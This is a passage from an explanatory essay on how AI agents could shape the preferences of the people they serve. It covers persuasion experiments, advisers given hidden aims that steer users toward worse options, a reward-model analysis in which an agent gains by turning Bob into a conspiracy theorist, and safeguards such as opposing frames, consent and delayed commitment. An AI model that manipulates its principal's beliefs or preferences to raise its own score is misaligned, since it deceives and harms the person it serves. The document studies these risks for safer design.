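An agent could go well beyond misremembering and change what a person thinks. In 2025, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues reported experiments in which nearly 77,000 British adults talked with 19 language models about political issues. Training a model to persuade made it up to 51 percent more persuasive, and telling it how to argue made it up to 27 percent more persuasive. Packing the conversation with factual claims worked best, but the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. More than a third of the change in opinion remained after a month.

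Adapting the argument to the individual added little in those experiments. This is mildly reassuring about agents that know their principals well, but the models had only a short conversation and a few facts about each person. A long-horizon agent would have years of its principal's messages and purchases, and it could also choose when to raise a subject and which options to show her.

In 2025, Sahand Sabour and colleagues ran a study closer to an agent's job, in which 233 people made hypothetical decisions about money and personal problems with help from an AI adviser. Some advisers were neutral and meant only to help, while others had a hidden aim of promoting a worse option. In the financial decisions, 62 percent of people whose adviser had a hidden aim moved toward a worse option, compared with 36 percent of those with a neutral one. Adding a set of psychological tactics to the hidden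 aim made no clear difference.

### When changing the person raises the score

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) shows that an agent can gain from changing its principal even when it is only trying to satisfy her and its company has given it no hidden aim. In the usual model of an AI system's task, each action changes the state of the world and earns a reward from a fixed formula. The paper's model adds θ, a variable for everything about the person that affects her judgments, including her preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each action can then also change θ, and with it the formula that determines the reward for the agent's later actions.

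In their simplest example, an AI system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob or do nothing. In his natural state, Bob scores being shown them at −100. Seeing them makes him a conspiracy theorist, who scores them at +100. If the system does nothing, he returns to his natural state. Suppose that doing nothing always scores 0 and that the system acts for three days. If Bob starts in his natural state and judges each day as he lives it, showing him conspiracy theories every day scores

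−100 + 100 + 100 = +100

and leaving him alone scores 0. The system therefore does best by turning Bob into someone who likes what it shows him. Bob on the first day would object, and Bob on the third day would be pleased.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that a designer might give the system. The table applies them to Bob over the three days.

| Objective | Whose judgment counts | What the system does | Main weakness |
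|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Bob each day, about that day | Influences him (+100) | Gains from any change that makes him easier to please |
| Final reward | Bob at the end, about every day | Influences him (+300) | Ignores what he wanted before the influence |
| Initial reward | Bob at the start, about every day | Nothing (influence scores −300) | Can lock in his first preferences |
| Natural shifts reward | Bob as he would have been each day without the system | Nothing (influence scores −300) | Gives up on helping him improve his preferences, and can still allow bad influence |
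| Constrained real-time reward | Bob each day, but the system must not alter how he develops | Nothing | Rules out good influence along with bad |
| Myopic reward | Bob today, about today only | Nothing (influence scores −100) | Misses delayed harm and makes the system less capable |
| Privileged reward | The version of Bob that the designer considers correct | Depends on the designer | Someone has to decide which version is correct |
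| ParetoUD | Every possible Bob, none of whom may do worse than without the system | Nothing | Often permits only inaction |

Five of the eight objectives leave Bob alone, but they can fail in other cases. If Bob starts as a conspiracy theorist, an agent that follows his initial preferences will keep him one, even if he later starts to recover by chance. In another example, Derek has a great ambition to be a poet but would hate the life. An agent that follows his ambition pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, even though he now scores it at −10 at every step. An agent that maximizes myopic reward avoids the problem with Bob but recommends clickbait, which pleases people at first but later loses their trust.

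Carroll and colleagues also prove a result for simple cases with two possible sets of preferences and a one-way change between them. An agent that maximizes real-time reward and plans far enough ahead will make the change if the person's average score afterward can be higher than the best average available without it. Suppose that talking the principal out of minding long commutes would annoy her, lowering her score by 100 points once, but make her easier to please, raising it by 1 point every day afterward. An agent that planned a month ahead would leave her alone, while one that planned four years ahead would gain more than 1,300 points by persuading her.

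A designer who chooses real-time reward and wants to forbid bad kinds of influence can't identify them from the reward numbers alone. Suppose the agent keeps signing the principal up for an evening running group. She hates the idea, scoring it −100, but once she has gone she scores each session +100. This example has the same mathematical structure as Bob's, yet many people would thank a friend for signing them up. Carroll and colleagues make the same point about their own examples, and conclude that designers can't avoid judging which influence is legitimate.

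Several of the objectives also require a baseline of what would have happened if the agent had done nothing. This baseline is easy to define for Bob, but much harder for someone whose agent found her last two jobs and her apartment, because without the agent she might be living in another city.

### Constructive Alignment

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, a workshop paper, start from the view that AI systems will inevitably influence preferences. They divide a person's preferences into layers, from short-term wants through practical goals and identity to broad values. The agent may then pursue her well-being only in ways that meet five criteria:

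- *Inner coherence* means keeping conflict between the layers low.
- *Reflective endorsement* means that the person, looking back at the end, doesn't reject what happened.
- *Bounded influence* limits how far and how fast the agent changes her preferences, compared with a baseline.
- *Epistemic integrity* means not making her more mistaken about the facts that her preferences depend on.
- *Empowerment under uncertainty* means keeping her options open when the agent is unsure what she wants.

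The fourth criterion is the easiest to measure. If the principal thinks a new job has a 90 percent chance of leaving her weekends free, and most people in that job work weekends, the agent can check whether their conversation brings her estimate closer to the truth. But an agent can steer her without saying anything false, by telling her only the facts that favor one job.

The agent could, in principle, measure coherence too. If her short-term wants rank three jobs one way and her values rank them another, it can count the pairs on which the rankings disagree. It could lower that count by helping her find a job that suits both her wants and her values, or by persuading her to stop caring about seeing her father. Kanwal and Tran intend the first kind of help, in which practical goals give way to deeper commitments, but their formula gives both kinds the same score.

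Their limit on influence is meant to rule out large changes of the second kind. It compares her expected preferences with the agent against her expected preferences under the baseline:

influence at time t = distance between (average θ with the agent) and (average θ under the baseline)

Nobody can observe the same person's values both with and without the agent's influence. A company could estimate a typical effect by randomly giving some users a more neutral agent, but that wouldn't show how the agent affected this principal. Averages can also hide influence. Suppose she would value a weekly free hour at $3,000 a year without the agent, and the agent is equally likely to push her to $2,000 or $4,000. Her expected rate is still $3,000, so the formula shows no influence. Comparing the full spread of outcomes would fix this particular problem.

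Kanwal and Tran say they haven't specified the layers, the baseline or how much influence is too much. They also concede that comparing with no intervention is a poor standard when someone's existing preferences come from addiction or discrimination. No agent could yet apply their criteria as a test, so they are best read as a list of what a designer has to decide.

### Teaching people to answer the way a model expects

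Some influence changes how people answer but isn't meant to change what they want. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues used a driving game in which a vehicle loses a point for each move, gains one for each coin and gains 50 for reaching a goal. People compared short stretches of driving, and an algorithm estimated the game's scoring from their answers.

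Such an algorithm has to assume something about how people compare stretches of driving. They might prefer the stretch that earned more points, or the one with better decisions. For example, one vehicle may have picked up two coins while driving away from the goal, and another may have driven straight toward the goal but not yet arrived. The first has more points so far, but the second made better decisions. If people judge by decisions and the algorithm assumes they count points, it will learn the wrong scoring.

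Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to make people's answers fit the algorithm's assumption about how they judge, rather than changing the assumption. They showed some participants the quantity that the algorithm assumed they were using, trained others to judge by it, and asked others a reworded question. Showing the quantity and training people to use it both brought answers close to what either assumption predicts. Rewording worked only for some assumptions in some settings. Training failed for one of the assumptions when people had to apply it to a new task, possibly because doing so was too tiring.

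Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say they were trying to change how people express their preferences, not the preferences themselves. This distinction is fair in the game because the scoring is fixed and the researchers know it, so they can check whether training helps the algorithm recover it. The practice questions for learning swing weights are justified in the same way, because they also have right answers.

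No one has a scoring rule for the principal's own life. Suppose an agent trains her to answer every question about her father with a dollar figure, because its formula needs one. Her answers will become more consistent and easier to use. She may have learned to express something she always felt, or she may have started to think of visits as things with a price, which some people would reasonably regard as a loss. More consistent answers can't show which happened, because the training was meant to produce them. A better test is whether her figures also predict something outside the training, such as which weeks she later describes as good ones.

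### Testing the safeguards

Since no formula separates help from steering, an agent's designers might rely on procedures that make steering harder.

An agent could present opposing frames, describing a four-day week both as Fridays off and as a 20 percent pay cut. James Druckman reported in 2004 that framing effects shrank, and sometimes disappeared, when people also saw the opposite frame. But in a 2010 study he conducted with Dennis Chong, people who heard opposing messages at different times tended to follow the latest one, so the agent should present both frames together. Seeing both still won't tell the person about a job the agent left off the list, or correct a false belief about what she chose last year. If she answers differently under each frame, the agent learns that her preference is unsettled but not how to settle it.

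A second elicitor, such as a friend or another company's agent, could ask the same questions without seeing the first agent's records. This would expose effects that depend on the first agent's wording or manner, but it works poorly once the influence has taken hold. If the first agent has spent a year moving the principal's valuation of a weekly free hour from $2,000 to $3,000, she will tell the second elicitor $3,000, and the matching answers will look like confirmation. The second elicitor therefore has to interview her early, and again later for comparison. Even then, two agents built on the same language model may steer her in the same direction.

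A delay before commitment works best against temporary effects. The students' exaggerated ratings of job features had mostly faded within a week, and so had much of the shift in Strandberg and colleagues' experiment. But some of that shift remained, and a month wasn't long enough to undo the effect of the language models' political arguments. A delay also does little if the agent keeps bringing up the decision, so the agent has to stay silent about it, or at least stop arguing for one side.

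Disclosing an influence seems to protect people less than one might hope, because they can't easily discount it even when they know about it. George Loewenstein and colleagues found in 2015 that telling people about the default in a hypothetical advance directive did little to weaken its effect. When Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues had people write about social issues with an AI system that suggested slanted phrases, the writers' opinions moved toward the slant, even when they were warned about it. Disclosure can even make an adviser's advice worse. In a 2005 experiment by Daylian Cain, Loewenstein and Don Moore, advisers who earned more when others overestimated the value of a jar of coins inflated their advice more when they had to disclose this incentive. A principal who learns that her agent earns a commission from an airline would do best to find another agent.

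Asking for consent beforehand lets the principal decide before the influence can affect her judgment. She might tell the agent to nag her about the dentist but never about her father. But she also has to decide before she knows what the change is like. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who asks her assistant to refuse all her future requests for unhealthy food and later tells it to order some anyway. If the assistant refuses, it holds her to what she wanted earlier, and if it complies, her earlier instruction had no effect. Broad consent, such as "Help me work out what I want", has the opposite weakness because it would permit almost anything.

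Asking people afterward whether they endorse an influence can detect influence that leaves them unhappy, as with Derek. It can't detect influence that succeeds completely, because the person judging it is the one the agent has produced. Bob the conspiracy theorist, for example, approves of everything that happened to him. Kanwal and Tran's second criterion has this problem because it relies on the person's judgment at the end, and final reward is the purest case. Telling people what happened doesn't reliably help either. When Halpern and colleagues told their patients about the ticked boxes and let them choose again, almost none changed their directives. The patients may have considered the matter and been content, or the ticked box may have created a preference that they now sincerely held.

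An agent could require both consent beforehand and endorsement afterward:

| Influence | Wanted beforehand? | Endorsed afterward? |
|---|---|---|
| Bob and the conspiracy theories | No | Yes |
| Derek and poetry | Yes | No |
| The principal and the running group | No | Yes |

Requiring both would protect Bob and, if the agent could predict his reaction, Derek. It would also stop the agent from getting the principal to run, even though she would be glad of it. She could make an exception by agreeing to something narrower than becoming a runner. For example, she could agree to four sessions, after which the agent would not mention running for a month and would then ask once whether she wants to go back.
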